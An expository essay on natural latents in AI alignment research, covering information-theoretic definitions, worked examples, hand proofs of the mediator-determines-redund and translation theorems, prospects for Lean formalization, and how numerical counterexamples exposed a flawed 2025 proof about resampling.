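# What machine-checked proofs about natural latents establish, and what they leave to experiment

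## Natural latents, and the difference between a theorem and a claim about the world

A natural latent is a hidden variable that accounts for everything two parts of the world have in common, and that an observer can learn from either part alone. Temperature is the standard example. Two distant pockets of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, and an observer can learn it by measuring either pocket. Beyond the temperature, an observer can learn almost nothing about one pocket from the other.

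The idea comes from research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. A trained AI system makes its predictions with internal variables that no person designed, and it may divide up the world quite differently from the way people do. The practical question is whether anyone can find a person's concept, such as "tree", among those variables. Wentworth (2021) explains in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that this matters because human values concern trees, cars and other people, not the microscopic states of matter that make them up. If nothing inside the system corresponds to "tree", an instruction to protect trees doesn't refer to anything the system represents.

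Checking that the system predicts well does not answer the question. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, trace the difficulty to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine: two models can make exactly the same testable predictions and still have radically different internal structures. They also give reasons for hope. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out most of the candidate meanings before hearing it, and neural networks appear to contain many variables that people can recognise. But observations like these show only that concepts often match. Wentworth and Lorell wanted a guarantee, that is, conditions under which one agent's concept must be recoverable from another agent's model. (An agent, here, is anything with a probabilistic model of its surroundings, whether a person or a program.)

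The natural abstraction hypothesis is the broader conjecture behind the mathematics. The conjecture is that most physical systems have compact summaries of only the information that matters far away from the system, that these summaries are the concepts people use, and that a wide variety of minds, human and artificial, come to use roughly the same ones.

This is a conjecture about real minds, and Wentworth calls it "an empirical claim". It says that the compact summaries exist for most systems and that they match the concepts of everyday thought and language, and both of these parts are fully empirical. It also says that different minds converge on the same summaries. Wentworth regards this part as more mathematical and would approach it by proving theorems, although experiments would probably have to show which theorems to prove.

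The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* disputes the hypothesis. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (May 2026) takes a middle position. It accepts that different learners often end up with the same concepts, but attributes this to similar environments and training pressures, so it expects the match to be fragile when the architecture or training objective changes.

### Entropy and information

The definitions use four quantities from information theory, all measured in bits. X and Y are two observables, variables that an agent can see and predict. L is a latent, a hidden variable in the agent's model that the agent uses to explain the observables.

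- Entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), is the average number of bits it takes to specify the value of X. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a variable with four equally likely values has 2 bits, and a constant has none.
- Conditional entropy, H(X|Y) = H(X,Y) − H(Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who has learned Y. It is zero exactly when Y determines X.
- Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is the amount by which learning Y reduces the uncertainty about X. It comes out the same with X and Y exchanged, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent.
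- Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|L) = H(X|L) − H(X|Y,L), is what Y still tells about X to someone who already knows L. It is zero exactly when X and Y are independent given L.

### Mediation and redundancy

A latent satisfies mediation, and is called a mediator, if the observables are independent once the latent is known. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with repeated rolls of a die of unknown bias. A run of sixes gives someone who doesn't know the bias reason to expect more sixes. Once they know the bias, earlier rolls don't help them predict later ones, because the bias accounts for all the dependence between rolls.

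Redundancy is the condition that each observable alone gives all the available information about the latent. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a photograph of a bicycle cut into small patches. If every patch shows some of the frame, any one patch is enough to determine the bicycle's colour. They call a latent a redund when each observable fully determines it, as in this case.

A natural latent satisfies both conditions, either of which is easy to meet alone. A copy of X is always a mediator, since someone who knows X can't learn more about X from Y. A constant is always a redund, because there is nothing to find out about it. To meet both conditions, a latent must hold enough information to be a mediator but nothing that only one observable reveals. Many pairs of observables have no natural latent.

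Redundancy has a weaker and a stronger form, which give different definitions of a natural latent. Real systems seldom satisfy either definition exactly, so each condition comes with an error, the number of bits by which it fails.

A stochastic natural latent has small values of

- I(X;Y|L), the mediation error,
- I(L;X|Y), what X adds about the latent for someone who knows Y,
- I(L;Y|X), what Y adds about the latent for someone who knows X.

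A deterministic natural latent has small values of

- I(X;Y|L), the same mediation error,
- H(L|X), the uncertainty about the latent that X leaves,
- H(L|Y), the uncertainty about the latent that Y leaves.

An author may report a latent's error as either the largest of the three numbers or their sum. The sum is between one and three times the largest, so the choice makes little difference to whether a latent is good, but it matters for comparing exact constants.

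Some authors write the same conditions as Kullback–Leibler divergences, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. For mediation, the divergence compares the true distribution of X, Y and L with the one that would hold if X and Y were independent given L. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen use the mutual-information form in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) and note that the two forms are equivalent.

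The relation between the two definitions follows from a short identity:

H(L|Y) = I(L;X|Y) + H(L|X,Y)

The left side is the deterministic error for Y, and the first term on the right is the corresponding stochastic error. The last term is the noise in the latent, meaning the uncertainty about it that remains once both observables are known. Since that term cannot be negative, a deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one, with errors no larger. The converse fails whenever the latent contains such noise.

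### An example with two blocks

Let X and Y each take the values 1 to 4, and group the values into two blocks, {1,2} and {3,4}. A fair coin flip determines the block, and X and Y are then drawn from that block uniformly and independently. Eight of the sixteen pairs can occur, each with probability 1/8. So H(X) and H(Y) are 2 bits each, H(X,Y) is 3 bits, and I(X;Y) is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 bit.

Let the latent L be the block label. X and Y are independent within a block, so I(X;Y|L) = 0. Each observable determines the block, since a 3 can only come from {3,4}, so H(L|X) = H(L|Y) = 0. The label is therefore an exact natural latent, and it carries the 1 bit that X and Y share. Each observable also has a bit of its own, its position within the block, which the label does not include.

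A reader's comment on Harwood and Gillen's post describes a larger version of the block example, in which X and Y are each strings of 2k random bits that agree in their first k bits and are otherwise independent. The k shared bits are then an exact natural latent. The block example is the case k = 1.

Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists if and only if X and Y are independent given some value that can be computed from either one alone. Here that value is the block.

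Now let the link slip. Nature picks X as before, but with probability 0.01 picks Y from the other block. Let L be the block of X. X still determines L, so H(L|X) = 0. Given the block of X, the chance of each value of Y does not depend on which member of the block X happened to be, so I(X;Y|L) = 0 as well. But someone who sees only Y will now name the wrong block one time in a hundred, and the remaining uncertainty is

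H(L|Y) = −0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.066 + 0.014 ≈ 0.08 bits.

Entropy, and so the error in bits, rises steeply as the slip rate increases from zero. A slip rate of one in a thousand would add about 0.01 bits of error, and one in ten would add 0.47, almost half of the label's one bit.

The slip also means that, by Wentworth and Lorell's criterion, an exact natural latent no longer exists. All sixteen pairs can now occur, so a function of X and a function of Y always agree only if both are constant, and a constant fails mediation because X and Y are still strongly dependent. The block label is almost as good as before, but a theory that covered only the exact case would not apply to it. Hardly any real pair of observables is free of slips, so theorems about natural latents are of practical use only if they tolerate errors.

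In the version without slips, we can add noise to the latent instead. Let L′ be the block label together with a fair coin flip independent of X and Y. X and Y are still independent given L′, so mediation holds exactly. Y already determines the block, and neither X nor Y gives any information about the coin, so I(L′;X|Y) = 0. Likewise, I(L′;Y|X) = 0. L′ is therefore a perfect natural latent under the stochastic definition. Under the deterministic definition, it has an error of 1 bit on each redundancy condition, since H(L′|X) = H(L′|Y) = 1. With ten coins, each of these errors would be 10 bits, while the stochastic errors would remain zero.

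| Latent in the block example | I(X;Y given L) | I(L;X given Y) | I(L;Y given X) | H(L given X) | H(L given Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A copy of X | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Block label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Block label with a coin flip | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Block of X, when Y slips 1% of the time | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |

The coin is artificial noise that can obviously be dropped, but natural examples are less tidy. In the comments on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, an August 2025 post whose proof later failed, a reader offers the example of the temperature of a room containing a mirror that may fog and skin that may show goose pimples. Given the temperature, the mirror and the skin are almost independent. Given the mirror, the skin adds almost no information about the temperature. Yet nobody can read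 the temperature in degrees off a foggy mirror, so the temperature is a stochastic natural latent but far from a deterministic one. The deterministic latent is a coarser variable, roughly whether the room is in the range where mirrors fog. As another commenter pointed out, the example works only if mirrors fog and goose pimples appear over about the same range of temperatures.

With dice, the same thing is a matter of degree. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* considers 1000 rolls of a biased die followed by another 1000, and says that either batch approximately determines the bias "to reasonable precision". The qualification is needed because the later decimal places of the bias are, for practical purposes, noise that 1000 rolls cannot determine. Rounding the bias removes them, but mediation fails if the rounding goes too far, because someone who knows only that the die favours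 six can still learn from the first batch how strongly it does, and so predict the second batch better. Whether a suitable level of rounding always exists is a hard question. A proof that Lean checked in August 2026 settles the question, up to a constant factor, for two observables with finitely many values.

### What a proof can settle, and what someone has to measure

Lean is a proof assistant, software that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of its logic. An author, human or AI, writes the definitions and the theorem in Lean's formal language and then supplies a proof, usually with the help of automated routines called tactics. According to *The Lean Language Reference*, each tactic produces a proof term, which spells out the reasoning in full, and a small program called the kernel has the sole function of checking these terms. A bug in a tactic therefore does not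 threaten Lean's soundness, because the kernel will reject a bad term whatever produced it. The reader has to trust the kernel and also read the theorem and its definitions as written in Lean. The manual's chapter on validating proofs separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and a reader can correctly conclude that a proof is valid while misunderstanding what it proves.

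The theorems about natural latents are conditional statements. The central one assumes that two agents assign the same probabilities to the observables, which is called agreement on observables. If one agent's latent is natural and the other agent's latent is a mediator, then the second latent determines the first, exactly or within a bounded error. A person can prove on paper that translation is possible if these conditions hold, and Lean can check the proof.

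A bridging claim is an empirical claim that a real system satisfies the conditions of a theorem. To make one about an image model, for example, a researcher would have to name two observables (perhaps two patches of a photograph), choose an internal variable as the latent, specify a population of photographs, and estimate the errors in bits. Applying the translation theorem would also require evidence about the other party to the translation, such as a person looking at the same photographs. Lean can check the inference from those estimates to a conclusion, but it can't check the estimates against the photographs.

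The block example shows that the two kinds of statement differ even in a trivial case. Given a slip rate of 0.01, arithmetic gives a value of 0.08 for H(L|Y), and nobody needs data to confirm it. Now suppose a researcher doesn't know the slip rate, draws 200 independent pairs, and finds X and Y in the same block every time. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, this result still allows a slip rate of about 1.5 per cent, and so an error of up to 0.11 bits.

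That estimate also holds only for pairs drawn in the same way as the sample. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* describes standard image classifiers that largely agree with people about ordinary pictures. Such a classifier may confidently label an apple a toaster after a change to the image that people barely notice. A researcher who compared classifiers with people only on ordinary pictures would record close agreement and miss such errors.

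## The core theorems, proved by hand

A mediator determines every redund. Wentworth and Lorell call this result Mediator Determines Redund, and their guarantee about translation between agents follows from it in a few lines.

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* gives an intuition for why the mediator should determine R. The mediator is like a pipe between X and Y, the only route by which information can pass from one to the other. If R can be worked out from X alone and also from Y alone, then X and Y share that information, so it must have come through the pipe. Anyone who knows what is in the pipe therefore knows R.

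Since real latents meet the conditions only roughly, the useful form of the theorem is an inequality. For any latents L and R,

H(R|L) ≤ I(X;Y|L) + H(R|X) + H(R|Y).

The terms on the right are the mediation error of L and the two redundancy errors of R. If all three are zero, L determines R exactly.

### The proof in information-theoretic steps

1. H(R|L) = I(R;X|L) + H(R|X,L). This is the definition of conditional mutual information. It splits the uncertainty about R into a part that X would remove and a part that would remain.
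2. H(R|X,L) ≤ H(R|X), because on average extra information never increases uncertainty.
3. I(R;X|L) ≤ I(X;Y|L) + I(X;R|Y,L). By the chain rule, the right side is what Y and R together tell about X, given L, and R alone can't tell more than R and Y together.
4. I(X;R|Y,L) ≤ H(R|Y,L) ≤ H(R|Y). X can't remove more uncertainty about R than there is, and dropping L from what is known can't reduce the uncertainty.

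Substituting steps 2, 3 and 4 into step 1 gives the theorem. We can also keep the terms that the inequalities throw away, which turns the whole proof into one identity:

I(X;Y|L) + H(R|X) + H(R|Y) − H(R|L) = I(R;L|X) + I(R;L|Y) + I(X;Y|R,L) + H(R|X,Y,L).

Every term on the right is an entropy or a mutual information, so none can be negative. A reader can check the equation by writing both sides as joint entropies, which leaves the same eight terms on each side.

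None of the three errors in the theorem can have a coefficient smaller than 1. For the mediation error, let X, Y and R all be the same fair coin flip and let L be a constant. Then H(R|L) and the mediation error are both 1 bit, and the redundancy errors are zero. For the redundancy error H(R|Y), take the block example with a 1 per cent slip, let R be the block of X, and let L be Y. Then H(R|L) equals H(R|Y), which is about 0.08 bits, and the other two errors are zero. Exchanging X and Y gives the case for H(R|X).

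### The original proof with diagrams

Wentworth and Lorell's own proof uses Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows point to each variable from the variables it depends on. Each diagram represents a factorization of the joint distribution. For example, X ← L → Y represents P(L)P(X|L)P(Y|L), which equals the true distribution exactly when L is a mediator. A diagram's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the true distribution from the factored one.

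The diagram R ← L → R, with two copies of the same variable, represents the condition that L determines R. It means that once L is known, one copy of R gives no further information about the other, which is possible only if L already fixes the value of R. The error of this diagram is H(R|L).

The main tool is the Dangly Bit Lemma. In any diagram that contains X, attaching a new copy of R to X by a single arrow increases the error by I(R;Z|X), where Z stands for all the other variables in the diagram. This increase is at most H(R|X).

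The proof starts from X ← L → Y, whose error is I(X;Y|L). Attaching a copy of R to each of X and Y gives R ← X ← L → Y → R and adds at most H(R|X) + H(R|Y) to the error. Dropping X and Y leaves R ← L → R without increasing the error, because dropping variables never increases a Kullback–Leibler divergence. The resulting bound is the same as before.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove three general rules for longer arguments with diagrams:

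- The Frankenstein Rule covers several diagrams of the same variables that are all compatible with a single ordering. A new diagram may take the incoming arrows of each variable from any one of them, and its error is at most the sum of theirs.
- Factorization Transfer applies when the true distribution is within ε bits of another distribution that fits a diagram exactly. The true distribution then fits that diagram to within ε bits.
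- The Bookkeeping Rule allows a move from one diagram to another, with no increase in error, whenever every distribution that fits the old diagram exactly also fits the new one exactly.

The first two rules come from splitting the divergence into one non-negative term per variable, and the Bookkeeping Rule follows from Factorization Transfer.

A reader later posted an alternative proof on the forum LessWrong as an exercise in understanding the paper. It follows essentially the same algebraic steps as above, starting from the definition of conditional mutual information, then applying standard inequalities and finally the two conditions. It is stated for any two disjoint groups of variables instead of two single observables. Its author says that the algebra is shorter, but that the diagrams provide tools for working directly with causal structures. The algebra looks like the better starting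 point for a proof assistant, since it doesn't require formalizing what two copies of one variable in a diagram mean.

The same post covers an older version of the theorem, which Wentworth and Lorell had proved for stochastic latents. That version needs a weaker conclusion, because the block label with an added coin flip is a perfect stochastic natural latent, but the plain block label is a mediator and gives no information about the coin. So a mediator L is only guaranteed to contain everything that R reveals about the observables.

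Even this requires a further assumption, that L and R are independent once X and Y are known. To see why, let X, Y and L be three independent fair coin flips, and let R record whether X and L match. L is a mediator because X and Y are independent given L. R is independent of the pair (X, Y), so its stochastic redundancy errors are both zero. But L and R together determine X, so R adds a full bit about X that L doesn't contain.

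The deterministic theorem needs no such assumption. Each error on the right side of its bound involves the observables and only one of the latents, L or R, so the bound holds however L and R are related.

### Smallest mediator, largest redund

A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund, so the theorem applies to it in two ways. Call the natural latent N.

If M is any other mediator, the theorem with N as the redund shows that M determines N. Every mediator therefore contains all the information in N, so N is the smallest mediator. If R is any other redund, the theorem with N as the mediator shows that N determines R, so N is the largest redund. If N and N′ are both natural latents, each determines the other, so they carry the same information under different labels, as Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures do. When the conditions hold only approximately, each leaves a bounded number of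 bits of uncertainty about the other.

Wentworth and Lorell take these properties as a reason to expect that many different systems will use natural latents. A system that has to predict Y from X through a narrow channel would benefit from passing on the smallest sufficient summary, and one that has to keep working when some of its inputs fail would benefit from tracking what it could recover from any of them. Their expectation rests on an intuition about what training or evolution tends to produce, which the theorems don't prove.

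### Translation between two agents

Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the observables X and Y. Alice explains them by a latent A, and Bob by a latent B. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two models agree on the observables and that each latent is a mediator in its own model. Alice doesn't know which latent Bob uses, so she wants a guarantee that any B satisfying these assumptions will determine A. By the translation theorem, she has this guarantee if and only if A is a natural latent.

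Bob doesn't have to be a machine or live at the same time as Alice. For example, Alice could be a physicist who wants today's concepts to survive in a future theory, as Newtonian concepts survive in general relativity as a limiting case.

The "if" half is the smallest-mediator property again. A is a redund and B is a mediator, so

H(A|B) ≤ I(X;Y|B) + H(A|X) + H(A|Y).

H(A|B) requires a joint distribution over A and B, which neither agent's model provides because neither contains the other's latent. If both models give X and Y the same probabilities, at least one joint distribution of all four variables matches both models. Usually many do, and the bound holds in all of them. For readers who still object to imposing a joint distribution, the LessWrong post suggests replacing entropy with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string, and reports that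 the derivation stays almost the same.

The "only if" half uses the fact that a copy of either observable is always a mediator, so Bob can use X or Y as his latent. If Alice's guarantee covers every choice Bob could make, it covers B = X and B = Y, so X and Y must each determine A. That is the redundancy condition, and A was a mediator by assumption, so A is a natural latent.

The argument also works when redundancy is only approximate, and the error bound at most doubles. X and Y are themselves exact mediators, so if every exact mediator leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about A, both redundancy errors are at most ε. Conversely, if both redundancy errors are at most ε, every exact mediator leaves at most 2ε bits of uncertainty about A.

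The "only if" half, though, depends on allowing a Bob who explains the data by memorising half of it, and he is an odd opponent. Wentworth and Lorell say that their conditions are the most general ones "absent further constraints". If Alice knew that Bob's latent was a complete record of X and Y, for instance, any summary of the observables would translate.

The theorem fails without the assumption that A is a mediator. Every latent determines a constant, so a constant would pass Alice's test while explaining nothing. More generally, the latents that every mediator determines are exactly the redunds, and a redund can leave out most of what X and Y share. For example, if X and Y are strings that agree in their first k bits, the first bit is a redund, but it leaves the other k − 1 shared bits unexplained.

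Readers of the LessWrong version of the paper pointed out that its diagram of the theorem omitted both this assumption and the requirement that the guarantee hold for every possible B. The surrounding text included both. Taken literally, the diagram is false, because if Alice and Bob both use a copy of X in the block example, B determines A, but A is not natural.

Redundancy over one observable would not be enough either. If A is a copy of X, then A is a mediator and X determines it. But if Bob's latent B is the block label, it leaves out the position within the block, so H(A|B) is 1 bit. The graphical proof fails here because R is attached to only one side of the diagram, so L never ends up between two copies of R.

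With more than two observables, a redund over any two of them is enough, provided that L makes those two independent. An analyst can pick the pair with the smallest errors, or combine many observables into two groups. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping for a die rolled 1000 times. One roll gives little information about the die's bias, but either half of the rolls gives a good estimate, so treating the two halves as X and Y will probably give a much better bound than treating every roll as a separate observable.

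The theorem guarantees that B contains the information about A, but it doesn't give a method for extracting A from B. Wentworth and Lorell note that agents who want to communicate must still work out which words refer to which latents.

### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell work out one example numerically. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1000 times, notes the median (in effect, whether heads or tails came up more often), and then does the same with another 1000 flips.

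Let X and Y be the two batches, L the bias, and R the median of X. The flips are independent given the bias, so I(X;Y|L) = 0. Carol computes R from X, so H(R|X) = 0. The only error is H(R|Y), because Y may have a different median when the coin is nearly fair.

The calculation of H(R|Y) uses the number of heads in each batch. Under Carol's uniform prior, the number of heads in Y is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1000, and a standard formula then gives the probability of each number of heads in X. A short script sums over the roughly one million combinations and gives H(R|Y) ≈ 0.058 bits.

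A rough estimate is consistent with this. A batch of 1000 flips determines the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is seriously uncertain only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. This happens about 6 per cent of the time, and the uncertainty is then at most one bit.

The printed formulas leave out the case of exactly 500 heads, which Wentworth and Lorell's script counts as a median of heads. Treating that tie as a third outcome would add less than 0.01 bits.

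The paper states the theorem with a single redundancy error ε for both observables, so the bound is the mediation error plus 2ε, or about 0.12 bits. But one of the two redundancy errors is zero here, and keeping them separate, which the paper leaves as an exercise, gives a bound of 0 + 0 + 0.058. The bias therefore determines the median to within 0.058 bits.

The true value of H(R|L) is lower still, at about 0.041 bits. The gap comes from the four terms that the proof discards from its identity. Three are zero here, and the fourth, I(R;L|Y), is about 0.017 bits. It is the information Carol would gain about the median of X by learning the exact bias if she already knew Y.

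*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves open whether a small conditional entropy implies that some function gives the right answer with high probability. It does for a variable with finitely many values, because a standard inequality limits the chance that the best guess is wrong to at most half the conditional entropy in bits. A bound of 0.058 bits therefore means that someone who knows the bias can guess the median of X with less than a 3 per cent chance of error.

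The median is a good redund but a poor mediator, so it is not a natural latent. If someone knows only that heads came up more often, learning X still gives them roughly 3 bits of information about Y.

### How well the theorems suit a proof assistant

The inequality in Mediator Determines Redund is Shannon-type, which means it follows from adding up non-negative multiples of basic inequalities of the form I(A;B|C) ≥ 0. Software has been able to prove such inequalities for decades. *Automated Proving of Shannon-Type Entropy Inequalities via Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Wong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Raymond Yeung reduced the search for the right multiples to linear programming, a standard optimisation method, and how a program called ITIP then carried it out.

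Such searches take much more computation as the number of variables grows. *An Automated Theorem Proving Framework for Information-Theoretic Results* (2021) introduced a successor, PSITIP, which Wong and colleagues tested with a limit of five minutes per problem. It solved all twenty problems with 10 or 11 variables and none of the forty with 12 to 15. Mediator Determines Redund has only four variables and 28 basic inequalities to combine.

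A solver's answer is not quite a proof, since linear programming "may cause numerical errors", according to *Proving Information Inequalities by Gaussian Elimination* (2024). The identity given earlier avoids this problem because all its coefficients are whole numbers and a person can check it on paper in a few minutes. A proof that short is unlikely to contain an undetected mistake, so a Lean proof would add only a little confidence.

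Most of what a Lean proof would need already exists. Terence Tao and collaborators formalised entropy and mutual information for up to three variables while working on the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a problem in combinatorics. Their chapter *Shannon entropy inequalities* includes the results that conditional mutual information is never negative and that extra information never increases entropy. Three variables are enough because Lean can treat a pair such as (R,L) as a single variable.

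The definitions need more thought. In *Aligning Information Theory and Formal Verification*, Yan, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that the information theory in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, was still incomplete. They built their own definitions of entropy and mutual information on top of it and compared these with the textbook versions before letting AI complete any proofs. In February 2026, members of the Lean community were still discussing how general Mathlib's definitions of conditional entropy and mutual information should be (*Zulip Chat Archive*, 2026).

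That choice affects even Carol's coin, whose bias can be any number between 0 and 1. A Lean theorem restricted to latents with finitely many values would not cover the paper's own worked example. Rounding the bias would fix this but would introduce a small mediation error. Both Lean projects also use the natural logarithm, which is a smaller problem. The inequality holds in any unit, but someone would have to convert the 0.058 from bits to nats.

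The translation theorem needs a more careful formal statement than the inequality does. It has to assume that Alice's latent is a mediator and quantify over every latent Bob might use, both of which are missing from the paper's diagram.

No Lean version of Mediator Determines Redund or of the translation theorem appears to be public. The Lean proof that Lorell (2026) announced in *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* is for a different theorem, which states that a good stochastic natural latent always implies a reasonably good deterministic one. Neither the post nor the discussion below it mentions a formal proof of the older theorems. Getting from a stochastic natural latent to a guarantee of translation requires Lorell's theorem and then Mediator Determines Redund, so the argument still relies partly on a hand proof.

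## A published proof that failed, and how computation exposed it

The translation theorem needs a latent that each observable nearly determines, and many natural examples, such as the exact bias of a die, don't meet this requirement. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that if X and Y have a stochastic natural latent with errors of at most ε, they also have a deterministic one, which would meet it. This latent would typically be coarser, with errors of at most Cε, where the constant C is the same for every pair of observables.

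The conjecture is easy to prove when the error is zero, because the values of X and Y must fall into blocks, and the block label is the deterministic latent. The hard part is showing that something similar holds when X and Y sometimes fall in different blocks.

On 21 April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof. A factor of 2 or 3 in the bound was acceptable, but the bound had to hold for errors of every size. They wanted the result partly because stochastic natural latents are easier to find in data, while deterministic ones are easier to reason with. An analyst can find a stochastic latent by looking for three variables, each of which makes the other two independent, and the conjecture would imply that a deterministic latent then exists too. Once they thought they had a proof, they wrote in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* that they expected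 to drop stochastic latents almost entirely and to base nearly all their later work on the result.

### Resample, optimise, merge

The proof appeared on 22 August 2025, with a factor of 9. It turns any stochastic natural latent L into a deterministic one in three steps.

1. Resample. Discard L, look only at Y, and draw a new value L′ from P(L|Y). Once Y is known, X says nothing about L′, so I(L′;X|Y) is exactly zero. The other two errors may grow, but supposedly to no more than 9ε.
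2. Optimise. Among the latents that are at least as good as L′ on every condition, take one whose errors are Pareto optimal, meaning that none of them can fall without another rising. Calculus then shows that if two values of this latent can both occur with the same value of Y, they imply exactly the same distribution for X.
3. Merge. Combine all such values. This makes no error worse, and afterwards each value of Y is compatible with only one value of the latent, so H(L|Y) = 0. With no noise left in the latent, H(L|X) equals I(L;Y|X), which is at most 9ε.

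The second move depends on the first. One author explained in the comments that Pareto optimal latents do not have the merging property in general. The two authors had noticed the property by assuming that one redundancy error was zero, at a time when they wrongly believed they had proved that resampling added no error.

By August they had a new proof of that step, which Wentworth and Lorell (2025) had published the day before in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. The lemma bounds I(L′;Y|X) by 9ε when both redundancy errors of L are at most ε. It also covers mediation, because the joint distribution after resampling, P(Y)P(X|Y)P(L|Y), is unchanged by swapping X and L, and the swap turns the redundancy condition into the mediation condition.

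### How the lemma got its factor of 9

The lemma measures errors by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P ln(P/Q). KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so P can be close to Q, and Q close to R, while P is very far from R. This makes it awkward to use in an argument with several steps, so Wentworth and Lorell tried to replace it with a measure that behaves like ordinary distance.

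They first reduced the lemma to the case of tiny errors. Let Γ be a latent that equals L with probability p and is otherwise a fixed, uninformative symbol. Every error of Γ is p times the corresponding error of L, and the same holds for the resampled versions. Any violation of the lemma would therefore yield another with arbitrarily small errors, so it would be enough to prove the lemma for tiny errors.

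For tiny errors, they argued, a Taylor expansion gives

D(P‖Q) ≈ 2 Σ (√P − √Q)².

The sum is the squared Hellinger distance, which is the squared straight-line distance between two lists of square roots. Three steps, each at most √(ε/2) long, connect the lemma's two distributions. Straight-line distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the distributions are at most 3√(ε/2) apart. Squaring that bound and doubling the result gives 9ε.

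The post also included a numerical search, and the results looked reassuring. The worst case it found corresponded to about 8ε, and Wentworth and Lorell took the details as a hint that the true factor was nearer 4. Jeremy Gillen commented at the time that he was suspicious of the shrinking step, which "feels like magic", though everything else made sense to him.

### The ratio that shrinking leaves alone

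In October 2025 Gillen and Alfred Harwood reported the mistake in the comments on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. The Taylor expansion is accurate only if P/Q is close to 1 wherever the probabilities matter. Shrinking the errors multiplies the relevant probabilities in P and Q by the same factor, so P/Q gets no closer to 1.

Their illustration has two outcomes, with P(0) = pz, Q(0) = qz, and the remaining probability on outcome 1. Take p = 0.1 and q = 0.001. As z shrinks, the KL divergence approaches 0.362z and the approximation approaches 0.162z. Both go to zero, but the KL divergence remains about 2.2 times the approximation. The expansion treats (√P − √Q)/√P as small, but at outcome 0 it is 0.9 for every z.

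One of the authors replied at first that this might not be fatal, because the neglected third-order term is multiplied by P and so goes to zero. The third-order term does go to zero, but the second-order term does so at the same rate, so the third-order term never becomes a smaller share of the total.

The value 2.2 is not the limit. Let r be Q(0)/P(0). For small z and r below 1, the KL divergence is about P(0)(r − 1 − ln r), and the approximation is 2P(0)(1 − √r)². The two agree to within 1 per cent at r = 0.95. As r approaches zero, −ln r grows without limit, while the approximation never exceeds 2P(0).

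### A counterexample with three outcomes

The proof has a bad step, and the lemma itself is also false, as a very small example shows. Let (X, Y) be (0,1) with probability t, (1,1) with probability t, and (0,0) with probability 1 − 2t. Let L be a copy of X.

X determines L, so I(L;Y|X) = 0. When Y is 1, which happens with probability 2t, X is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so I(L;X|Y) = 2t bits. The larger redundancy error is therefore 2t.

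Now resample from Y. When Y is 0, L′ is 0. When Y is 1, L′ is a fair coin flip. Someone who knows only that X is 0 thinks L′ = 1 extremely unlikely, with a probability of about t/2. But if they then learn that Y is 1, the probability jumps to one half. KL divergence charges for that surprise by its logarithm, and the new error is

I(L′;Y|X) ≈ (t/2)(log₂(2/t) + 1.44) − t bits.

| t | Larger redundancy error before resampling | I(L′;Y given X) after resampling | Ratio |
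|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻³ | 5.2 × 10⁻³ | 2.6 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.02 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.1 |
| 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 2.02 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10.1 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 1.66 × 10⁻⁹⁸ | 83 |

No fixed factor works for every row of such a table. The lemma assumes that every combination of values has positive probability, but giving the missing combinations a probability far smaller than t satisfies this assumption and hardly changes the errors. Resampling from X instead would avoid the problem in this example, but both choices fail if we combine two independent copies of the example and exchange X and Y in the second.

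This does not refute the conjecture, because L is a copy of X and so is already a deterministic natural latent with an error of 2t. L stops being a good latent only after the proof's first step changes it.

### Numbers that looked like rounding errors

Harwood and Gillen had planned to try for the bounty through a project at the research group Dovetail. When the proof was published before they could do so, they set out to understand it and improve the factor of 9. They looked for numerical evidence that a smaller factor was possible, but their code produced a ratio above 10. They estimate that they spent about 20 hours on the work before finding the flaw, then several days checking.

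"I was totally convinced it was a numerical error," Gillen wrote in the discussion of *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. He and Harwood had been through the proof and felt confident of every step, so he spent a full day looking for a bug in his own code. Wentworth and Lorell had earlier seen similar counterexamples, with nearly all the probability on one outcome, and had also attributed them to numerical error.

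The guess was reasonable because the violations are largest when some probabilities are tiny, which is where standard arithmetic is least reliable. Ordinary floating-point numbers carry about 16 significant digits, so a program stores 1 − 10⁻⁹⁰ as exactly 1. Some of the later counterexamples used probabilities of 10⁻⁹⁰ and 10⁻⁹¹, and in the three-outcome example the ratio passes 9 only when t falls below about 2 in 100 billion.

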